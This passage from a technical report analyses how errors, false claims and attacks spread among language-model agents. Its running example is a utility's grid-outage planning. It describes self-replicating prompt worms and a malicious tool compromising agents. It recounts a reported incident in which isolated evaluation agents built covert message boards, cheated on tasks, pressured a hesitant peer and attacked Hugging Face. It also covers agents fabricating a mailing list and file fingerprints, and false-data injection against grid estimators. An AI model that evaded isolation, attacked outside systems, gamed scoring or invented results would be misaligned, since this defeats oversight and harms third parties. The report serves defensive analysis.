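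To judge a claim, the recipient needs to know where it came from as well as who delivered it. *Delegation Without Trust* requires each agent's authority to be traceable to a permission that a person granted. That trace would show that D was allowed to write its note about the generator, but not that the information came from a contractor's ticket. If the system attached the ticket number to the claim and kept it through every summary, P and R could distinguish the contractor's statement from a simulation result. Software outside the models would have to attach and preserve the number, because an agent that rewrites the note could leave it out.

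## How errors and attacks spread from agent to agent

Suppose agent D wrongly notes in the case file S that no generator needs to run during the outage. The harm depends on how many other agents read the note, how likely each one is to repeat it, and whether anything corrects it. Two simple models help estimate the harm: a chain, in which each step uses the result of the step before, and a web, in which one agent's output goes to several readers at once.

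### Errors in a chain

A simple outage request takes about five steps: D summarises the ticket, P plans the study, G runs it, P draws a conclusion and R drafts the work order. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then the probability that all n steps are right is

$$p^n$$

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, all five will be right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774). For all five to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

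The result doesn't depend heavily on the steps failing independently. If each of the five steps fails in 5% of cases, the share of cases with no failure must be between 75%, when the failures never coincide, and 95%, when all the steps fail on the same cases. Correcting errors can make a bigger difference. A check that caught half of the faulty answers and raised no false alarms would cut the error rate from 23% to 11%.

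Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how much a chain of three agents corrects errors. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed both and gave the final answer. The 673 questions covered general exam subjects, logic and programming. The table shows the number of wrong answers, calculated from Barrak's percentages, for the pipelines with GPT-4o as the planner.

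| Questions | After the planner (average) | At the end, GPT-4o in all three roles | At the end, Claude Sonnet 4 as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exams (263) | about 107 | 60 | 24 | 20 |
| Logic (283) | 81 | 81 | 55 | 44 |
| Programming (127) | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the two later agents removed nearly half of the planner's errors on the general exams but made no net difference on logic and programming. Barrak concludes that most errors that remained at the end began with the planner.

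Many more errors disappeared when other models followed the planner. However, Gemini alone did at least as well as the pipeline in which it was the critic, so the improvement may have come mostly from a stronger model solving the question again rather than from seeing the earlier work. Barrak also reports that executors and critics repaired 1–10% of answers, but these rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair.

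An operator has no correct answer to check a new grid study against, so it would have to test each step on cases with known results. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes scoring every agent's output in a chain. The score combines a comparison against reference material with a language model's judgement, and gives the judgement more weight when there is little reference material.

### Failures in recorded runs

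Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for causes of failure in 1,642 records of complete runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework. Six experts studied about 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, after agreeing with human experts on 94% of labels in a test.

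| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring task requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

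A single agent can also act against its own reasoning. Excluding such failures, misalignment between agents accounts for about 19% of the total. In one such case, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor did not ask, and logins kept failing.

The verification failures suggest that checking agents like C may miss serious errors. In one run, agents working as a software team wrote a chess program and approved it because the code compiled, even though the program did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the result against the task's purpose, one framework's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points with the same model.

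These runs used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. The categories still apply to newer work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to classify a failure in which a forecasting pipeline gave a confident probability because its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

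Such failures are hard to notice. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, runs that go wrong often finish without an error signal, and language models that judge the runs afterwards may disagree about the cause. An operator that monitors its agents only for crashes and error messages would miss these runs.

### Errors in a web

Let m be the number of agents that read an output, and q the chance that a reader accepts a fault in it and passes it on. Each faulty agent then produces, on average,

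$$R = mq$$

new faulty agents. Those produce R² more, then R³, and so on. If R is below one, the expected total, including the first agent, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

If R is above one, the sum has no limit and the fault can spread through a large part of the network. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for the early spread of a disease.

The formula assumes that there are many agents, so a fault can always reach new readers. It also assumes that there are few loops, so two faulty agents rarely reach the same reader, and that each reader accepts or rejects the fault independently. A system of five agents breaks the first two assumptions. The last column of the table gives the exact expected total for five agents that all read one another's output, if each link has a single independent chance to pass on the fault.

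| q | R when m = 4 | Total from the formula | Total in a group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | No limit | 3.1 |

In the group of five, there is no sharp change as R passes one. At q = 0.3, where R is already above one, there is still a 24% chance that all four readers reject the fault. R is still useful for comparing designs. In the outage example, D sends messages only to P, so m is 1 for those messages. A note in the shared store S has four possible readers, so R can be up to four times as large.

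Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, extend this model to allow for correction and for networks of any shape. In one set of their simulations of 32-agent networks, the chance that a false claim reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% at R = 0.64 to 19.6% at R = 1.20. The threshold was therefore gradual even in a network of that size.

They then gave one of six copies of the language model grok-4.3 a false claim in each of 36 made-up tasks and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average number, R, was 0.667 with two neighbours, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five. A third of the exposed agents adopted the claim each time, so R grew in proportion to the number of neighbours, as the simple model predicts.

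The researchers followed 12 of the tasks until the claim stopped spreading. When all six agents were connected, R was well above one, but on average only a third of the other five, about 1.7 agents, ever adopted the claim. The average number of immediate neighbours that adopted it across all 36 tasks was the same, so later rounds seem to have added little, although the samples are too small to be sure.

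Removing connections also leaves agents with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues calculate that if every source is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. In their example, a network can reach that accuracy and keep R below one if every agent has the same number of neighbours, between 16 and 24. If agents accept false claims twice as readily, no network can do both. The calculation assumes that sources make independent errors, which is doubtful for agents that use the same model or data.

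If each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, q falls as m rises and R stays the same. An agent that broadcasts full messages to everyone has no such limit, so adding readers can raise R.

### Repeated rounds and the shape of the network

In the simple model, each reader has one chance to accept a fault, but agents often exchange messages over several rounds and see the same claim again. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked one false claim through such discussions in networks of four shapes. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim as true or relied on it for its conclusion. They used the results to estimate the chance that an agent would pass the claim to a reader in one round.

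| Shape of the network | Estimated chance of passing on the claim per round | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 100% |
| Layers that pass work down a chain | 0.92 | 92% |
| Layers whose members also talk to one another | 0.85 | 82% |
| Mesh, with no centre | 0.37 | 98% |

In the mesh, the claim had by far the lowest chance of passing from one agent to another, but it still reached nearly all of them. Repetition helps explain this. An agent with one faulty neighbour and a 37% chance of accepting the claim each round has a 75% chance of accepting it within three rounds. In a mesh, it may hear the claim from several neighbours at once.

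The agents also rarely dropped the claim. Xie and colleagues estimated that at most 2.5% of those holding it gave it up in each round. In their model, a claim grows at first if

$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta$$

where β is the chance of passing it on, ρ(A) measures how strongly connected the network is, and δ is the rate at which agents give the claim up. When δ is close to zero, even a small β is enough. Making agents a little more sceptical would therefore slow the spread without necessarily changing the outcome, unless something also removed false claims after agents had accepted them.

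Independent acceptance, the third assumption behind R = mq, is also doubtful. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repetition can reinforce a claim and how agents store and reuse unverified claims. In the outage example, P might read D's note about the generator in S and then find the same statement among G's assumptions. The match would look like confirmation, even though G had copied the statement from D.

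A third of the other agents adopted a claim in one experiment, compared with 82–100% in the other. The experiments used different tasks and different rules for exchanging messages, so a utility can't take its value of q from either one. The utility could estimate its own q by putting harmless false details in test tickets and counting how many agents repeat them.

The best network is probably somewhere between isolated agents and fully connected ones. Niu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. A star network makes checking easier because all messages pass through one point, but in Xie and colleagues' experiment, every agent in a star ended up holding the false claim. P is at the center in the outage example, so a mistake P accepts can reach D, G, C and R in the next round of messages.

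### Instructions that copy themselves

An ordinary error may disappear when an agent summarises the text that contains it. An attacker can make a malicious instruction more likely to survive by adding a command to copy the whole instruction into the agent's output. An agent that obeys passes the instruction to the next agent, so this self-replicating prompt spreads much like a computer worm.

In 2024, researchers simulated an attack called Agent Smith on up to a million agents that could process images and talked in random pairs. The attack started with one altered image and spread from agent to agent. If every agent talks to one other per round, the number of affected agents can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds. In the same year, other researchers built Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory.

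These demonstrations used models that are long out of date, so they show that such attacks are possible but are weak evidence of how often they would succeed today. In the outage example, a planted instruction would reach P only if D's summary kept it. It would be more likely to get through if D pasted whole tickets into S. The chain could also continue outside the utility if R's work orders went to a contractor whose agent used them to write the next ticket.

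### Overload, invented results and a bad tool

According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), connecting agents makes some existing failures more or less common and creates failures that no agent could have alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case that combines several failures of both kinds.

Their system has planning, retrieval and execution agents that delegate tasks and choose tools without strong checks. A small flaw makes them repeatedly change the plan and hand one another vague tasks. In the outage example, P might ask G to study "the line in the ticket" when the ticket mentions two. G returns the task as unclear, and P writes a new plan with the same ambiguity.

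The formula for spreading faults also describes this workload. If each task leads to r new tasks on average, one request produces an expected total of 1/(1 − r) tasks when r is below 1. That is 2 tasks at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. This threshold matters for workload even in a small system, because a fault in the outage example can affect at most five agents, but those agents can keep sending one another tasks indefinitely.

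Next, the extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then make up results, and the agents that depend on those results accept them as true. For example, G's simulation might time out after checking 60 of 185 contingencies, and G might report that it found no violations. That would be true of the 60 cases, but P would read it as the result of a complete study.

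When an agent chooses a malicious or badly configured outside tool, the tool can return harmful instructions that compromise another agent. Because the agents trust one another, wrong information can then spread, and the attacker can gain access to sensitive documents in the retrieval system. The operator can lose the service, the accuracy of its results and the confidentiality of its data in a single incident.

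The agencies do not say how likely this sequence is, and any step in it might not happen. But testing each part alone would miss it, because in this scenario an agent chooses the bad tool only after the overload has degraded the system.

### The Hugging Face incident

The examples so far assume that the designer knows which agents are connected. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability under reduced safeguards, agents that the company had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation was unrelated to infrastructure operations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

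METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents turned a service for installing software into a message board, then exploited security flaws and used exposed credentials to reach outside systems. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main board began on 8 July with one agent's request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages.

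Agents had also left messages for one another on an earlier board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first known message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know about it. They rebuilt the service for other reasons, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

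Most of the agents on the new board were stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had found the answer to their task by cheating but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They shared this assumption on the board, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. The false claim had spread between agents and helped to cause the attack, which did not improve their scores.

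Tasks also spread from agent to agent. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it, sometimes through other agents. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. One agent noted that its task did not authorise it to harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

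METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked some of the communication, and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long records. Agents at a utility would also have less reason to behave this way, because most would have tasks they could complete and nobody would have asked them to break into software.

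The shared channel did not need an attack to form. OpenAI says that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for its own later use and other agents found it. Any shared store could become such a channel, including a log folder, a cache or a list of saved simulations. If G names its simulation cases and every user of the simulator can see the names, G is connected to every other agent that uses the simulator, even if the operator's diagram shows no connection.

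## Shared data, shared models and false agreement

Agents can also fail together without exchanging any messages. In the outage example, G runs the grid study and C checks it, but both read the network database M and may run on the same language model. The more likely C is to agree when G is wrong, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that G is right.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of faults. If the second check is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the first missed, the checks are independent, and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of faults get past both.

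Reliability engineers seldom assume full independence. A common simplification, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a cause that makes the others fail too. If p is the chance that one check misses a fault, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The first term covers misses with a common cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With p = 5% and β = 0.2, the terms are 1% and 0.16%, so 1.16% of faults get past both checks, more than four times the rate for independent checks. The table applies the formula to 10,000 faults and extends it to a third check that shares the common cause.

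| β | Faults that pass two checks | Faults that pass three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 116 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 250 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |

If the checks are independent, the third removes nearly all the remaining faults. At β = 0.2 it removes only 15 of 116, and further checks cannot bring the total below βp, which is 100. Separate development does not guarantee a β of zero. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

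For G and C, β depends on the kind of fault. If G removes the wrong line from the simulation, C can compare the line number with the request and will probably notice the mistake. But if a rating in M is wrong, C compares G's figure with the same wrong rating, so its check can't catch the error.

Suppose an operator tests C on 100 faulty studies, of which 80 contain a mistake by G and 20 rely on a wrong record in M. If C catches 95% of G's mistakes and none of the wrong records, it misses 4 + 20 = 24 faults, a miss rate of 24%. A test that used only G's mistakes would have given a miss rate of 5%.

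Two agents can miss the same fault because they run on similar models, because one adopts the other's answer, or because both rely on the same wrong record. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

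Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. An operator that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

The 60% figure, which is sometimes mistaken for β, measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong, which β helps to calculate. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If they are both wrong on 10 questions, a 60% agreement rate gives 6 shared wrong answers. If they are both wrong on 50, it gives 30. To estimate β, an operator would have to give both agents the same faulty cases and count how many both miss.

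Models can also fail on the same question without agreeing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of these questions every model chose the same wrong option, while on others the answers were spread widely. An operator who sees widely spread answers can at least tell that something is wrong. These models are old, but the distinction still matters when choosing how to combine agents' answers.

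*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote did not always select that answer. The vote included weaker models, so a vote among only the best few might have done better.

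Shared errors also make an agent less reliable at checking another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. If C checked G's reasoning against its own, C would approve the errors they shared.

### Agents that adopt one another's answers

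Even models with different weaknesses can end up agreeing if they see one another's answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered each question alone, then again after six other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how many of its originally correct answers became wrong.

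Across the largest models of five series, the average rate was 23.5%, with 24.4% for GPT-4o and 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. In another version, the six participants answered correctly for several rounds before giving a wrong answer. The average rate then rose to 31.3%, and GPT-4o's to 37.9%. A good record made the other participants' mistakes more persuasive, so a checker that has seen G be right a hundred times may be more likely to accept its errors.

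A history of errors had an even larger effect. When the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the correct answer, the models abandoned their own correct answers 47.2% of the time on average. The earlier conversation seems to have affected how they treated the new answer, since simply copying the majority would have kept them correct. A checker with a long shared history may therefore trust other agents' answers too much or too little.

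In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested when four small models adopt a majority's answer. For factual questions, they used only those that the model had answered correctly alone. A model was more likely to switch to the majority's wrong answer when it had been less confident in its own. In the one model they analysed by subject, conformity was also higher in subjects where the model was less accurate. This is unfortunate because people most want a second opinion on hard questions.

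Unanimity mattered more than the number of participants. When the others gave different wrong answers, adding participants had little effect. A single dissenter reduced conformity in the more susceptible models, even though the dissenter's answer was also wrong. Zhu and colleagues also reduced conformity by replacing the repeated answers with one sentence stating what everyone had chosen.

Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date. But the tendency persists, as in the grok-4.3 agents that adopted a neighbour's false claim.

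A simple precaution is to hide the first answer from the second agent. In the outage example, P sends G's result to C, so C knows the expected answer before it begins. P could instead ask C to work out which limits apply to the line, and software could then compare the two answers. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of blind voting and suggest varying the order in which agents contribute. Hiding G's answer would not help if the error were in M.

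### When the check and the advice use the same data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* is the most direct test of this problem in a power grid. The experiment described above tested whether language models would notice false readings from solar installations. In the paper's main experiment, Xia tested gates without language models. Many proposed gates simulate an action and block it if the simulation breaches a limit, so they depend on the same grid data as the agent.

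Xia simulated a true distribution grid, based on a public test network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. The operator had a separate model built from its records, along with noisy measurements and forecasts of demand. Groups of installations asked to export more power, and each gate had to approve or reject the request without access to the true grid. A request was unsafe if it would push any voltage on the true grid more than 5% above nominal. The 1,654 cases were all close to this limit.

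Some cases had accurate data. In others, an attacker controlled the readings from either every solar installation or only the group making the request. The rest contained accidental errors, such as an installation listed on the wrong phase, a line with higher impedance than recorded, or a voltage-control setting recorded as on when it was off.

The attack worked because the grid had few other instruments near the installations. Tests for bad data look for readings that differ greatly from the state estimate, but with few other readings nearby, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the solar installation reports. For the typical power reading in Xia's grid, a false increase of 100 kilowatts would move the estimate by about 99 kilowatts, leaving a mismatch of only 1 kilowatt for the tests to detect.

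The table shows how the gates performed. The last column gives the share of safe requests each gate rejected when all the data were accurate.

| What the gate does | Unsafe requests approved, all solar readings false | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in records | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the action and tests for bad data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
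| Also asks four solar installations for their voltages again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Compares four customer meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Recalculates the final voltage from the four meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Same, then tries part of the action first | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Asking the installations again did not help under attack, because the second reading came through the same channel and the attacker sent the same false values. It only looked like a second source. A safety margin blocked most unsafe requests only when it was so large that the gate also rejected every safe one.

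Customer meters were a separate source of voltage data, but how the gate used them also mattered. Comparing the estimate with the meters often failed to expose the attack, because the attacker had changed the estimate at only a few points. The better gate added a second check for requests that had passed the ordinary simulation. It started from the voltage measured at each meter instead of the estimate, added the increase the grid model predicted, and rejected the request if the total exceeded the limit.

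Xia also tried adding the meter readings to the state estimator, as an engineer might. The estimator averaged them with the false readings and corrected only about 16% of the error. When Xia set both methods to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator led to approval of 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct calculation. Giving all the solar readings much less weight nearly closed this gap, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

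The best gate then failed against an attacker who adapted to it. The attacker reported that the installations were already producing almost their maximum, so the model predicted that they could add little more, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia fixed the flaw by calculating the increase from the export limits the operator had set, but further adapted attacks still succeeded 20% of the time. The meters had provided an independent voltage reading, but the predicted increase still came from data the attacker could change.

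Wrong phase records were harder to deal with, because the operator used the same records to interpret the customer meters. The last gate in the table helped by applying a quarter or half of the request and measuring the change in voltage. If the voltage rise differed from the prediction, something was wrong with the model. The gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests when the phase records were wrong.

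In a final experiment, two Claude models could call the best gate as a tool, and they did so in 93% to 100% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce excessive voltages, which occurred in 21 of 328 unsafe cases when the tool was optional and 26 when it was compulsory. Nearly all of these came from actions that the gate had approved. A simple script that never called the gate benefited more from compulsory checking, which blocked all its unsafe actions but also all its safe ones.

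The percentages come from a demanding test on one simulated grid. Real requests would often be further from the limit, so the better gates would reject fewer safe ones. The attacker knew the operator's model and measurements, while the simulation ignored delays in reading meters, which can last minutes. The tests with language models used one company's models and only 50 cases per condition. None of these limitations affects the basic result that repeating a check on the same false data gives little protection.

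### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, and each has its own computer and memory. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes an episode from mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event for 100 people.

One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of reporting that the list was missing. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

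According to Reid and colleagues, the agents treated the file's existence as proof that the list was real. Agents had also written the claim into their own memories, and AI Digest's timeline records that o3 reported digital fingerprints (codes calculated from a file's contents) for files that did not exist. An agent looking for confirmation could find it in the chat, the shared files and its own notes, but all of it originated in o3's invention.

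The agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so using models from different companies did not prevent the error. The error might have been worse with four copies of o3, but no comparison tested this. Using different models can reduce the chance that several of them invent the same list, but it offers much less protection once the list is in a file they all read.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement and estimates that it wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time. She describes the Village as an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment", so the episode cannot show how often such errors happen. She also reports that agents at the end of 2025 fabricated less and stayed on task longer than those at the start.

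### Counting sources instead of agents

The empty file would have been less convincing if the shared folder had recorded the provenance of each claim, meaning where it came from. The other agents and the people watching could then have seen that Sonnet created the file after a request from o3, with no source behind it. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared records so that agents can distinguish generated material from verified material and give more weight to what has been verified.

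Xia offers a more exact way to use such labels. Write π(e) for the set of all channels and records that a piece of evidence e depends on. An error in any member of

$$\pi(e_1) \cap \pi(e_2)$$

can make both pieces of evidence wrong together. If G's study depends on the ticket, the simulator and M, and C's check depends on the ticket and M, the overlap contains the ticket and M. C can catch a problem with how G used the simulator, but its agreement gives no assurance about the rating in M.

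The case file S also needs provenance labels. If G copies D's note about the generator and P plans around it, the labels could show that all three entries are based on one contractor's ticket.

Software outside the models has to attach these labels, as with the ticket numbers discussed earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents give references for the key parts of their answers. This helps reviewers, but a model can invent a reference, just as o3 invented its fingerprints. Provenance also shows only where a claim came from, so a rating can be wrong even when the record correctly identifies the engineer who entered it.

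### When redundancy helps

The Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they recommend human approval as well as agreement among agents. They also recommend using a secondary agent to check new tasks against policy before they are carried out.

This advice is sound protection against one faulty or compromised agent, which could no longer act alone. But the recommendation for multi-agent approval does not require the agents to use different models or data. The operator in the outage example could meet it by adding a second checker that also read M, and all three agents could still accept the same wrong rating. Human approval would add little protection if the person saw only R's draft.

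Redundancy helps against errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as misreading a table. In the debate experiment described earlier, a simple vote among five answers did better than a single run. Using different models can help with weaknesses they do not share, but operators would need to measure how much it helps on their own tasks.

Redundancy works far better when each check uses new evidence. In Xia's tests under attack, the best gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one customer meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen. However, false rejections rose from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen, because every extra meter was another chance for a small measurement error to block a safe request.

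For the outage example, this suggests giving C a source outside M, such as the original engineering drawing for the line, and having it find the rating before it sees G's answer. If someone copied the rating from that drawing into M, C could then catch a typing error or later tampering, but not a mistake in the drawing itself.

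## How wrong advice reaches the physical system

Suppose the false rating of 125 megawatts in database M has got past G and C, and R has drafted a work order for an outage that would push 120 megawatts onto a neighbouring line whose true limit is 100. The mistake still exists only as text and must pass through several more steps before it affects the grid. Each step offers a different chance to stop it.

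| Step | What can stop the mistake | Typical time available |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed advice | Someone compares the draft with a source outside M | Days for planned work, minutes in an emergency |
| Human judgement | The approver notices a conflict with experience or other instruments | The same, shared with every other waiting decision |
| Order | The crew or power station that receives it objects | Minutes |
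| Control system | An interlock or limit check rejects the command | Seconds or less |
| Protective devices | A relay disconnects the equipment | As little as a tenth of a second for a short circuit |
| Physical effect | Other lines have spare capacity, or staff cut off some customers | Minutes while a line heats up, almost none once a cascade starts |

On Tuesday morning, staff order the line out of service. The recipient sees nothing unsafe at the substation, so has no grounds to refuse. The control system then checks the command. An interlock, which blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, might stop someone from earthing a live line, but opening a healthy line is routine. Checks on a command's format don't help either. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) simulated attacks in which a program proposed 421 unsafe commands to a small test grid. A format check let all 421 through because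 they were correctly written.

The neighbouring line now carries 120 megawatts. If the alarm system takes its limit from M, it does not go off. Over several minutes, the metal heats up and expands, and the line sags. If the line touches a tree, a relay detects the short circuit and opens the breakers. This protects the line from damage, but its 120 megawatts then shift onto other lines, which may be close to their own limits.

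Missing or late advice can be as harmful as wrong advice. If an agent stops working before it reports an overload, staff may see no alerts, just as on a normal day. Much older software failed this way in 2003.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. MISO, a regional organisation, was responsible for monitoring the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and others nearby.

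| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator gives a poor solution |
| 13:31 | A large FirstEnergy generating unit shuts down | FirstEnergy does not run a contingency analysis |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:54 | | The backup alarm server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
| 15:05 | The first major line trips | Neither control room notices |
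| 15:32 | A second major line trips | MISO calls FirstEnergy about an overload four minutes later |
| 15:41 | A third major line trips | FirstEnergy's staff begin to realise that their computers have failed |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips | The last chance to prevent the cascade has passed |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units are offline | |

MISO's estimator failed because its model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes to investigate, fixed the error, forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. When colleagues restarted it at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because the model had the wrong status for another line. A MISO staff member mistakenly said this line was in service, and the confusion lasted until someone phoned the neighbouring grid to check. The estimator and contingency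 analysis returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the stalled alarm program moved intact to the backup server, which then failed too. The alarm system had no alarm for its own failure. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were working.

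Much of the correct information was available throughout, because FirstEnergy's other software still collected valid readings and sent them to its neighbours. One neighbour, AEP, phoned at 14:32 to report that a shared line had briefly tripped, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's staff saw no problem because they had received no alarm.

The three major lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, and none was loaded above its emergency rating. After the first loss, the reliability rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but the second line tripped after 26 minutes. AEP then asked for a reduction in power transfers across the region. Such requests usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the third line tripped within six minutes of this one. The Task Force calculated that the reduction would have had little effect anyway.

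Cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. Staff could have ordered this, but they would have had to disconnect many customers while their own screens showed no emergency.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". This is a fair judgement about responsibility, but the software failure also affected which decisions seemed reasonable. An operator that adds agents could make the same mistake if an agent that has received no data for an hour produces a shift briefing that lists no new problems. Showing the time of the last successful update beside each piece of advice would make the missing data easier to notice.

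### False data that fits the model

The faulty line records at MISO produced a visible error because the readings didn't fit the model. But in a 2009 paper on false-data injection, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can change readings without causing such a mismatch.

In a simplified model of the grid, the readings z depend on the grid's state x, roughly the set of voltage angles at its nodes, through

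$$z = Hx + e$$

where H describes the network and e is measurement error. The estimator finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits best, then tests whether the leftover mismatch, $z - H\hat{x}$, is suspiciously large. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimator now finds $\hat{x} + c$, and the mismatch is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

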